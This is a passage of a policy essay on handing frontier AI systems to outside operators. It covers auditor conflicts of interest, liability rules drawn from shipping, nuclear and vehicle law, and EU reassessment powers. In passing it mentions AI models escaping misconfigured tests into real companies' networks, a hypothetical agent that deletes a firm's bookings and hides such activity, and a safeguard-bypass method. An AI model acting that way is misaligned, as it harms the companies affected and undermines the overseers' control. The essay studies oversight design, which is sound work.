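When Exelon took over running the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant, the plant's owner had little to fear because the two companies sold most of their electricity in different places. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, sell similar products to many of the same customers. A rival running OpenAI's service would see OpenAI's customer list, the model's weaknesses and probably the methods that made the model work. It could also let the service slow down so that customers leave.

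A rival acting as supervisor might be too strict, because every delay it imposed would help its own sales. This bias is the opposite of a hired consultant's and almost as unhelpful, since the regulator could not tell whether the rival was being overcautious or responding to a real danger.

A regulator with no alternative to a rival developer could borrow a team from that company instead of handing it the system. The team would work on the original developer's site, report to a manager appointed by the regulator, and not work on competing products for a year or two afterwards, but its members would still remember what they had seen. Deloitte's disclosure of other banks' confidential information shows that even a firm whose business depends on discretion may fail to keep one client's information from another.

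Shareholdings can create a milder version of the same conflict. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, and Goodfire now has researchers inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, the Illinois Senate text would prevent it from hiring Goodfire as its auditor but would not stop OpenAI from doing so, because the rule covers only interests between an auditor and its own client. California's wider ban on relationships that impair independence might apply. There is no evidence that Goodfire has favoured Anthropic, but a regulator would want a company in this position to disclose its investors.

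#### The operator earns more by staying

The foreclosure consultants billed for a task that grew as it went on, and had little financial reason to finish early. An outside operator on a monthly fee would be in the same position. Suppose it earns $3 million a month, of which $600,000 is profit. If it reports six months ahead of schedule that the developer is ready to resume control, it gives up $3.6 million in profit.

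The regulator could offer a completion bonus larger than that, but the operator might then hand the system back too soon. It seems safer to have someone other than the operator judge whether the developer is ready, and to hold back part of the operator's fee until the developer has run the system for a while without serious trouble. Paying the operator a share of revenue would also be a problem, because the operator would lose money whenever it shut the model down.

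### The Gujarat experiment

In most of these cases, the effect of the payment arrangements is hard to separate from everything else that went wrong. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan isolated that effect for pollution audits in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year.

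The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For two years, starting in 2009, the new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the audit, to see whether they matched.
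4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that some auditors chose numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at those that had polluted most. Owners seem to have cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report, so the reform would probably have achieved less under a regulator that ignored its auditors.

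Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement probably didn't come from simply finding more honest auditors. But every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

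### The price of an honest report

A calculation shows why the old system failed. Suppose an assessor finds a serious fault, and reporting it brings a 50% chance of losing $10 million of future work from the client. Reporting honestly then costs the assessor $5 million on average. If the assessor softens the report, the chance of being caught is 10%.

penalty needed = (chance of losing the work × value of the work) ÷ chance of being caught

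With these invented figures, the penalty has to exceed $50 million, because a 10% chance of paying $50 million also costs $5 million on average. New York's three payments were between $10 million and $25 million, so they would not have deterred anyone on their own, though the suspensions made the actual penalties larger.

Each reform in Gujarat changes a different number in the table. Random assignment cuts the chance of losing work to 10%, which is not zero because the client may still complain to the regulator. Central payment leaves the client in control of only $2 million of work, for services other than the audit. Rechecking a random fifth of reports raises the chance of being caught from 10% to 28%, assuming that a check always exposes a softened report.

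| Reform | Chance of losing work | Work at stake | Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $10 million | 10% | $50 million |
| Random assignment | 10% | $10 million | 10% | $10 million |
| Central payment | 50% | $2 million | 10% | $10 million |
| Repeat checks | 50% | $10 million | 28% | About $18 million |
| All three | 10% | $2 million | 28% | About $0.7 million |

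The bonus for accuracy in Gujarat's second year worked much like a penalty, since an auditor caught giving a false reading would lose it.

The calculation leaves out honesty, professional pride and the clients an assessor might gain by being known as strict. Many assessors would report the fault anyway. But a regulator writing a rule for the whole industry has to plan for those who would not. With all three reforms, a penalty that even a small nonprofit could pay could be enough to deter them.

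### Changing the incentives of AI assessors

The calculation also applies to METR, even though it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR needs a company's permission to study its unreleased models, and METR's influence and probably its donations depend on that work. A developer can punish a harsh report by offering less access next time, so independent funding solves only part of the problem.

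A regulator could remove much of this threat by assigning assessors itself and giving them a legal right of access. This could work even with a small pool of assessors. If only two organisations were qualified to test for deception, and the regulator chose between them by lot, each could expect about half the work regardless of what its last report found. The regulator would have to draw lots separately for each subject, because a biosecurity specialist such as SecureBio could not replace Apollo Research in testing for deception.

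The Illinois Senate text already contains the beginnings of a central fund, because it would charge each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. The state could add the auditors' fees to that charge and pay the auditors itself. Developers would pay the same total but could not withhold payment from an auditor they disliked.

Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. A second engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model is trying to deceive. A regulator could still repeat some tests or check a sample of the alarms an assessor dismissed. It could also plant known faults in a test environment and see which ones the assessor reported.

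To check an auditor's findings, the regulator would need the whole report. Under the Illinois Senate text, the developer sends the state a copy with sensitive material removed, and may also redact the report that officials ask to see. Another clause implies that officials will sometimes hold an unredacted version, but does not give them a clear right to demand one. If a developer removed the evidence behind a finding, the state could not check whether the auditor had interpreted that evidence correctly.

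An assessor's employee may also have a conflict of interest because they hope to work for the developer, which can offer far more than a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so the company has promised a safeguard that California's legislature removed from AB 1405. The promise would be stronger if the assessors or a regulator could enforce it.

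### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers

An assessor also depends on the developer's employees, who can lose their jobs over what they tell it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI said they had done so more than once, and not only in their dealings with outside evaluators.

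In a public note on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three fired safety researchers had disclosed. They wrote that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to argue over the details, saying that they generally keep employment matters private. Financial Express reproduces the note in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

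The researchers give a quite different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

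Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denies leaking any. OpenAI accused Wang of accessing an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public statements. The company may have evidence that it cannot fairly publish, and an employer has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But OpenAI has not said publicly what Korbak should not have told METR. Without at least one example, employees who deal with assessors cannot tell what they may say, and the cautious ones will say less than they are allowed to.

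The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. But OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, though the assignment was narrower than METR had wanted.

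Even a body that refuses payment can have reasons to stay quiet about a company it hopes to examine. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It may have had nothing reliable to add, or may have owed OpenAI confidentiality, but OpenAI was then finalising its contracts with assessors, and public criticism might have put METR's access at risk.

The new state laws offer little help to an employee in Korbak's position. Illinois's Senate text protects employees of a frontier developer who report serious dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list private auditors or assessors among those recipients. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers who work for the auditor, but not those who work for the company under audit.

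A legislature could close the gap by adding approved assessors to the list of people employees may safely tell. It could also require a developer to give written reasons before dismissing an employee it appointed to work with an assessor, and to let a neutral reviewer see the evidence in private. Under such rules, OpenAI could have proved its case without publishing its secrets, or the researchers could have cleared their names.

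## Who answers when developer and operator are different bodies

When one organisation builds an AI system and another runs it, each can blame the other for an accident. The developer can claim that the operator ignored an alarm, the operator can claim that the model had a hidden fault, and both may be partly right. The developer knows which weaknesses it found in testing but may not see what happens after a handover, while the operator has the records of the accident but may not understand why the model behaved as it did.

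A victim usually knows less than the developer or the operator and may have to sue both to find out what happened. A regulator that brings in an outside operator therefore needs to settle in advance who will compensate victims. Lawmakers and courts have given different answers for ships, nuclear plants, driverless vehicles and AI systems in Europe.

### The tests involving Irregular

AI companies already face this problem when outside firms help test their models. In 2026, models from several laboratories reached real companies' systems during misconfigured tests involving Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models.

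Whoever set up the tests is the most obvious party to hold responsible for the misconfiguration, but more than one organisation can control parts of a test. One may supply the model while another builds the imitation network, and either may have the job of watching the agents and cutting their connection. An evaluation firm that built the network could argue that the laboratory should have warned it how easily the model would leave the test. The laboratory could argue that it had asked for a sealed environment and received an open one.

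The incidents involved models from several laboratories, so a shared weakness in the testing arrangements seems more likely than a fault in one model. Still, a laboratory that supplies a model capable of breaking into networks has good reason to check the test environment before testing starts. A contract can set how the laboratory and the evaluator divide the costs, but it cannot remove the claims of a company that did not sign it.

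Showing that everyone else tested models the same way would not necessarily help them either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

### Pilots whom the shipowner did not choose

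Courts have dealt with a similar problem in shipping for more than two centuries, because a port that requires a pilot puts an outsider in charge of someone else's ship.

#### Two American decisions

In July 1863 the British steamship China, leaving New York for Liverpool, ran into the brig Kentucky and sank it. New York law had compelled the captain to take a licensed pilot. The crew obeyed the pilot's orders, and nobody disputed that the collision was entirely the pilot's fault. The China's owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a pilot the state had forced on them.

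In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision caused by a pilot the law had required it to take. Under maritime law, the collision gave the victims a lien, a claim on the ship that remained even if the ship was sold. The court reasoned that the pilot worked for the ship's benefit and at its owner's expense, and that the master could still remove a pilot who was drunk or plainly incapable. It also thought a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", because he could seldom pay for a large loss.

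The same court ruled for a shipowner in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). The French steamship La Bretagne, also leaving New York under a compulsory pilot, had struck a pier and caused more than $13,000 of damage. Maritime law did not then cover damage on land, so the pier's owner had to sue under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a shipowner was not liable at common law for a compulsory pilot's fault. An employer answers for its employees because it chooses them and gives them orders, and the shipping company had not chosen this pilot.

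The pilot alone was at fault in both cases. The brig's owners could recover from the ship, but the pier's owner could not make the shipping company pay. That difference did not depend on who could have prevented the accident. Congress largely removed the difference in 1948 by extending maritime law to damage that ships cause on land.

#### Britain changes its mind

Section 633 of Britain's *Merchant Shipping Act 1894* used to exempt shipowners from paying for damage caused by the fault of a compulsory pilot. British courts had read earlier versions of this defence narrowly, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1868. The owner had to prove that the pilot was at fault and that no mistake by the crew had contributed, so a lawsuit could easily become an argument about who had done what on the bridge.

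The defence was hardest on people with small boats and on dock owners. Sir Joseph Compton-Rickett told the House of Commons that they could recover no more than £100 from the pilot, although ships sometimes did thousands of pounds' worth of damage (Hansard, 1913).

Three members spoke against ending the defence. Major Guest complained mainly that the change had come up at the last moment. Richard Holt said it was unfair to charge owners for the misdeeds of someone they could not control. Watson Rutherford predicted that masters who might have to pay for an accident would overrule their pilots, which would defeat the purpose of requiring pilots. But Leslie Scott, who had represented Britain in international talks on collisions, argued that the defence made masters feel less responsible and take less care, because the owner escaped liability if a pilot made a mistake and the master did nothing.

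Rutherford and Scott each described a risk that would also arise with AI. A developer that must pay for accidents has a reason to warn the operator, but also to interfere. A regulator could reduce interference by letting the developer send warnings or ask for a stop while leaving other decisions to the operator.

Parliament ended the defence through section 15 of the Irish Statute Book's *Pilotage Act, 1913* (1913), which made shipowners liable for damage under compulsory pilotage just as if it were voluntary, from 1918 at the latest. The *Pilotage Act 1987* (1987) keeps that rule and limits the pilot's own liability to £1,000 plus the pilotage charges for the voyage, although a pilot who endangers the ship or people aboard through neglect can go to prison for up to two years.

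A ship's owner knows more about it than the pilot does, so the 1987 Act also requires the master to tell the pilot of any known defect that might materially affect navigation. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is an offence. A regulator could easily copy this duty by requiring an AI developer to disclose a model's known faults to the new operator.

The cap on liability is harder to copy. It would let a small nonprofit run a model without risking bankruptcy over one mistake, but a limit of £1,000 would give an organisation almost no financial reason to be careful. A ship's pilot has other reasons to be careful, including their own safety aboard the ship.

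### Nuclear operators pay even for other companies' mistakes

Almost every country with nuclear liability laws makes the plant's operator solely responsible to victims, according to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*. Lawyers call this channelling. The Paris Convention, the main western European treaty on the subject, makes the operator strictly liable, which means that it pays even if it did nothing wrong (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention*, 2020).

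A victim therefore does not have to find out whether a pump failed because its manufacturer built it badly or because the plant's staff neglected it. The victim sues the operator, which must have insurance or other funds available. Assuratome's *TPL-Nuclear Operations*, an insurer's guide, notes that the operator can recover the money from others in only a few cases, mainly where a contract allows it or where somebody meant to cause the damage. Concentrating liability this way also lets insurers put all the cover they can offer into one policy instead of dividing it among the operator and its suppliers.

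Compensation for nuclear accidents is still limited. The Paris treaty and a supplementary one provide a total of €1.5 billion for victims (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2017). The operator and, beyond its liability limit, the country where the plant stands provide the first €1.2 billion. The participating countries jointly contribute the remaining €300 million. The United States also limits the industry's liability, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

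Anyone using this system for AI would first have to decide who counts as the operator. Under the Paris treaty, the operator is whoever the public authority recognises as such, which may not be the company that runs the plant day to day. If the United States had used that test at Fort Calhoun, the owner would probably have been liable for any accident, because it kept the licence while Exelon ran the reactor.

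Liability can also move with dangerous material. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2025) explains that national law may allow a carrier of nuclear substances to take over the operator's liability. The carrier must request this and have its own insurance, and the operator must agree. Under the Paris treaty, a public authority must also approve. An AI handover could work similarly, with liability passing to the new operator at a stated hour once its insurance is in force. If the developer opposed the handover, the regulator's order would have to replace the developer's consent.

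Channelling liability to the operator would suit victims of AI accidents better than it would suit regulators. A regulator may have brought in the operator because it found the developer unfit, and channelling would then excuse that developer from paying for its model's accidents and remove much of its financial reason to repair the model. Kierans and colleagues instead use nuclear law to argue that AI companies should stay responsible for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if poor security made it possible.

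### Driverless vehicles and the insurer that pays first

In Britain, a person injured by a driverless car can be compensated before anyone decides who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was legally responsible.

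The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 helps with that second step because it divides the safety duties between the authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator. In the earlier example of the lorry with a dirty sensor, the insurer would first pay the people hurt. It could then investigate whether the self-driving entity should have designed the lorry to stop. The injured people would not have to investigate this themselves, and the insurer would be much better equipped to do so.

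Insurance is the weak point of this approach for AI. Insurers can estimate the cost of car crashes from decades of claims, but they have little experience of accidents involving frontier models. Compulsory cover would also need much higher limits, because the 2018 Act caps the insurer's liability for property damage at £1.2 million per accident, far too little if an AI agent disabled a large company.

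### How Article 25 of the EU AI Act moves a provider's duties

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, roughly the organisation that develops a system, or has somebody else develop it, and markets it under its own name. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, describes Article 25 as a way to make accountability follow control. Another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

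- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original developer then stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new provider, supplying the information, technical access and other help the new provider can reasonably expect. The developer does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

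An external operator that ran a high-risk system unchanged, under the developer's name, would probably be a deployer, which has fewer duties than a provider. If it retrained the model or put its own name on the service, it might become the provider. This could discourage the operator from making substantial safety improvements, since they could bring it many new obligations. A regulator could avoid the problem by stating in the handover order who is responsible for which changes.

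Other parts of the Act would help investigators after an accident. Fabiano notes that high-risk systems must record events automatically and that deployers must keep the records they control. A victim's lawyer might be able to use these records to find out whether an alarm sounded and who saw it.

But Article 25 does not determine who compensates the victim. The EU abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and can treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It lets individuals claim for injuries and some property damage, but a business that loses money because of an AI agent must rely mainly on national law.

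### One accident under each rule

Suppose a regulator puts an outside operator in charge of a developer's model. An agent using the model enters a freight company's network and deletes its bookings, and the company loses $50 million. The operator has only $5 million to pay claims unless the law requires it to buy insurance. The developer can afford the full amount.

The operator's staff could have caused the accident by dismissing an alarm, although the developer had done everything properly. Or the developer could have known that the model sometimes hid such activity and failed to tell the operator, whose staff did nothing wrong. The table shows how each rule would apply to AI by analogy if any limit on liability were high enough to cover the loss.

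| Rule | If the operator ignored an alarm | If the developer hid a fault |
|---|---|---|
| *The China* | The freight company claims $50 million against the model; its owner, the developer, can recover up to $5 million from the operator | The freight company claims $50 million against the model, at the developer's expense |
| *Homer Ramsdell*, and Britain before 1918 | The operator pays $5 million and the freight company loses $45 million | The developer pays $50 million |
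| British pilotage today | The developer pays $50 million and recovers a token sum from the operator | The developer pays $50 million |
| Nuclear channelling | The operator's insurance pays $50 million | The operator's insurance pays $50 million, and can recover it from the developer only if a contract allows |
| UK automated vehicles | The insurer pays $50 million and probably cannot recover it from the operator, its own customer | The insurer pays $50 million and claims it from the developer |
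| EU AI Act | The Act does not decide; under national law the operator might pay $5 million | The Act does not decide; under national law the developer might pay, if the freight company can prove its fault |

The rule in *The China* would be awkward to enforce against an AI model. A court can hold a ship in port and sell it, but a model loses value within months, and its owner may have other copies. The freight company would do better with a claim against the developer's revenue.

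Splitting the loss equally can discourage repairs. Suppose the hidden fault has a 10% chance of causing the $50 million accident, and the developer could fix it for $3 million. The average loss is $5 million, so the repair is worth making. But if the developer expects to pay only half of any loss, its average cost is $2.5 million, and it saves money by leaving the fault alone.

Under channelling, the developer would save the full $3 million by not repairing the fault. The operator could offer it $4 million to make the repair, and both would be better off. But the operator will not make that offer if it does not know the fault exists. A duty to disclose defects, like the ship master's, would therefore be useful under any of these rules.

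The British vehicle scheme seems the best starting point for AI, because it pays victims quickly and can still make developers pay for faults they hid. Until insurers sell enough cover, a legislature could make the developer pay victims first and let it recover money from the operator for the operator's mistakes. The operator would then need enough insurance to give it a reason to avoid those mistakes.

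### Who should have the final say

If an operator has to pay for accidents, it will want the authority to prevent them. *Final Authority in AI Governance*, by Zexun Wang of Ond Holdings, argues that the organisation that bears the consequences of an AI system's action should usually decide whether the action goes ahead. Wang mainly means the system's business customers. When an agent is about to send documents to an outside law firm or change live software, the model's developer cannot tell whether the customer has approved that firm or how much a failed change would cost.

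This is a good argument for leaving ordinary business decisions to customers. It helps less in choosing between a developer and an external operator, because the law partly determines which of them bears the consequences. Nuclear channelling would put the consequences on the operator, and British pilotage law would put them on the developer. The freight company in the example suffers the original loss but has no authority over the model under any of the rules. A legislature has to decide who is best able to prevent accidents before it can sensibly decide who should pay.

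Wang accepts that the developer may be the only one to see some dangers in time, and concludes that developers may deserve an emergency veto over releasing a model, though not control over their customers' everyday decisions. After a forced handover, however, the regulator may no longer trust the organisation best able to recognise the danger. The developer could keep a duty to warn and the power to stop the model, while only the operator or regulator could restart it.

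The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports Wang's point about developers. *The Law of Stop* recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself but did not know where it came from. An external operator would need warnings from outside companies as well as from the developer.

Giving several organisations the power to stop a system does not ensure that any of them will use it. *The Law of Stop* describes an accident in February 2026 at a Massachusetts station, where Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. People passed him for more than 20 minutes, and he died ten days later. Any of them could have pressed the stop button, but none had been given that job. A handover order for an AI system should name the organisation that must act on an alarm and hold it liable if it fails to act.

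## Reassessment: tightening, lifting or ending the requirement

A regulator that brings in an outside operator needs a way to reconsider, because the facts may change after it decides. The developer may hire better staff, the operator may perform badly, or a new model may replace the one that caused the trouble.

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may run again.

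American officials had to improvise a way to restore access in June 2026, after their export control directive led Anthropic to take two models offline. Access returned in stages, and Claude Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the known method of bypassing its safeguards. This was quick, but blocking one method does not show that there are no others.

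### What can reopen a decision

Five things can reasonably prompt a reassessment. For each, a law should specify who has to prove their case, because that party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It should also specify which conditions apply until the regulator decides. The table shows a workable set of defaults.

| Trigger | Who has to prove what | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The regulator, if the order expires on that date; the developer, if the order continues until someone lifts it | The order stays in force |
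| An incident | The regulator, that the incident exposed a weakness | The regulator can tighten the conditions temporarily |
| A change to the system | The developer, that the changed system is no more dangerous | The old version keeps running under the old conditions, and the new one waits |
| New evidence | Whoever presents it | Nothing changes unless the danger is urgent |
| The developer's request | The developer, that circumstances have changed since the decision | The order stays in force |

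Under a limit like the FRONTIER Act's 90 days, an understaffed regulator could miss the deadline and lose a justified order. An order with no expiry date can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply, because nobody at the agency has time to review it.

An incident need not count against the developer. If the outside operator ignored an alarm, the regulator may need to replace the operator or return control to a developer that has improved.

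The EU already lets developers request reassessment of a different kind of decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a general-purpose AI model as presenting "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. The designation brings extra safety duties. According to *Article 52*, a page of the Commission's guide to the AI Act, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation after reassessment, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

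The waiting period stops a company from repeating the same request every week, but it also delays a company that fixes its problem in a month. The route covers only models that the Commission designated by its own decision, not those that qualify automatically because of the computing power used to train them.

### What European regulators can do

The AI Act does not mention outside operators, but it lets regulators re-examine a system already on the market. The Act treats AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, separately from the general-purpose models inside them.

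#### Articles 79, 80 and 82 for AI systems

Article 79 covers systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. As set out in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original text, the procedure works as follows:

1. A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, evaluates a system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
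3. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. If somebody objects, the Commission has to decide within six months of being informed.

The burden of proof is therefore on the authority at first, but a provisional ban can last half a year before anyone decides whether it was justified. The periods are shorter, at 30 and 60 days, for practices the Act prohibits outright.

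Article 80 covers systems that a company has wrongly classed as less than high-risk. The authority can evaluate the system and, if it disagrees with the company, order it to meet the high-risk requirements. The company faces a fine if it fails to comply or if it chose the lower class to avoid those requirements.

Article 82 of the EU AI Act applies when a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The national authority can require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. A law on outside operators would need a similar provision, because new evidence can reveal a danger even if the developer has broken no rule.

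The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change these three articles. But they postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 80 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80*, but an authority that reclassified a system today would have almost no high-risk requirements to enforce. Article 82 has much the same problem. Article 79 is more useful for now, because authorities can use it against prohibited practices and breaches of the rules on telling people they are dealing with AI.

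The amendments also move some enforcement from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office now supervises systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model inside them, as ChatGPT was by OpenAI, with some exceptions such as systems used in courts. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to look into it, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

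#### Articles 92 and 93 for general-purpose models

The powers over the models themselves took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not change either article. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. The office can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

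The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms:

- the Commission considers an expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months;
- the developer can object to an expert, with reasons;
- access can include the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can see;
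- the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

On paper, this is much more than OpenAI's assessors negotiated for themselves. The last term is particularly useful because a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In an emergency, however, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The developer can then lose sales for months even though no breach has been proved.

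A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The European Commission's *Article 93* does not appear to prevent a developer from offering to accept an outside supervisor, so such a commitment may be the closest current European law comes to the requirement. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures do not work, the Commission relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

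Those grounds mostly help a regulator that wants to tighten the conditions. A developer that no longer needed its supervisor would want a right to ask for release. The 2026 amendments come closer to providing one for AI systems, because the AI Office can reopen a case after a material change in the facts, either "upon request" or on its own initiative.

#### How the powers are working so far

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If those are not enough, it can use its formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

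The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Mondaq reports that some requests concerned the security and monitoring of models, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not described their training data properly. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

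The evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If each evaluation took six people four months, as Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI did, the unit could complete 18 a year with all its staff working on nothing else. Independent experts could add to that, but other organisations draw their assessors from the same small pool.

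The AI Act also leaves a gap before release, because it generally does not apply to research and testing on a model not yet on the market. The July attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. A regulator supervising a developer's internal tests would need the power to reassess them, which the Act does not clearly provide.

### Britain's power over vehicle authorisations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. For example, it might restrict a car to motorways after repeated mistakes in towns, or suspend its authorisation while engineers repair its software.

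Under the ordinary procedure in the schedule published by the UK Parliament, the government must send the authorised self-driving entity a notice of what it intends to do and why, and consider the entity's reply before acting. The vehicle can presumably stay on the road in the meantime, so this procedure would be a poor choice if the car had just driven through a red light.

After the decision, the company bears the burden of proof. It can appeal to a tribunal on grounds including a mistake of fact, an unreasonable decision or a procedural error. If the government acted because a vehicle broke a traffic law, the company can try to show that the vehicle did not break it. A tribunal that accepts any of these grounds must allow the appeal and can order the government to undo its decision, according to the UK Parliament's text.

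The grounds for appeal concern whether the suspension was justified when it was imposed. A company that accepts that it was, and has since repaired the fault, has nothing to appeal and must persuade the government to lift the suspension. An AI law should let a court decide whether the order was justified and the regulator decide whether the developer is ready to resume.

None of this has been tested in a real dispute, because the full scheme is not yet running. Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) noted in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that only the Act's general provisions were in force in August 2025.

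### Four requirements that regulators relaxed or ended

Regulators in other industries have had to decide when somebody no longer needs outside supervision. They have used quite different tests.

#### Fort Calhoun had to keep running well

America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, allowed the Fort Calhoun reactor to restart more than 15 months before ending its special oversight. During that time, inspectors checked whether the owner was carrying out the improvements it had promised to make after the restart.

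A reactor was released only after it had performed well over a sustained period of running. An owner can repair equipment while a reactor is shut down, but inspectors cannot tell whether the staff will catch new faults until some occur. Similarly, an AI developer could pass every inspection while its model was offline and then miss the first real alarm.

Exelon, the outside operator, stayed on after special oversight ended because the NRC had never ordered the contract and had no reason to end it. A regulator that wants the original developer to take back control has to write that into the operator's contract at the start.

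#### Clozapine is still dangerous

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in patients whom other drugs have not helped. It causes severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, in roughly 1 patient in 100. For years the FDA required doctors to test patients' blood and report the results to a central programme, and pharmacies could not supply the drug without those results. Patients had tests weekly for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

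In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's requirements were not necessary for safe use. The FDA told doctors and pharmacies in February 2025 that they no longer had to take part, and formally ended the programme that June.

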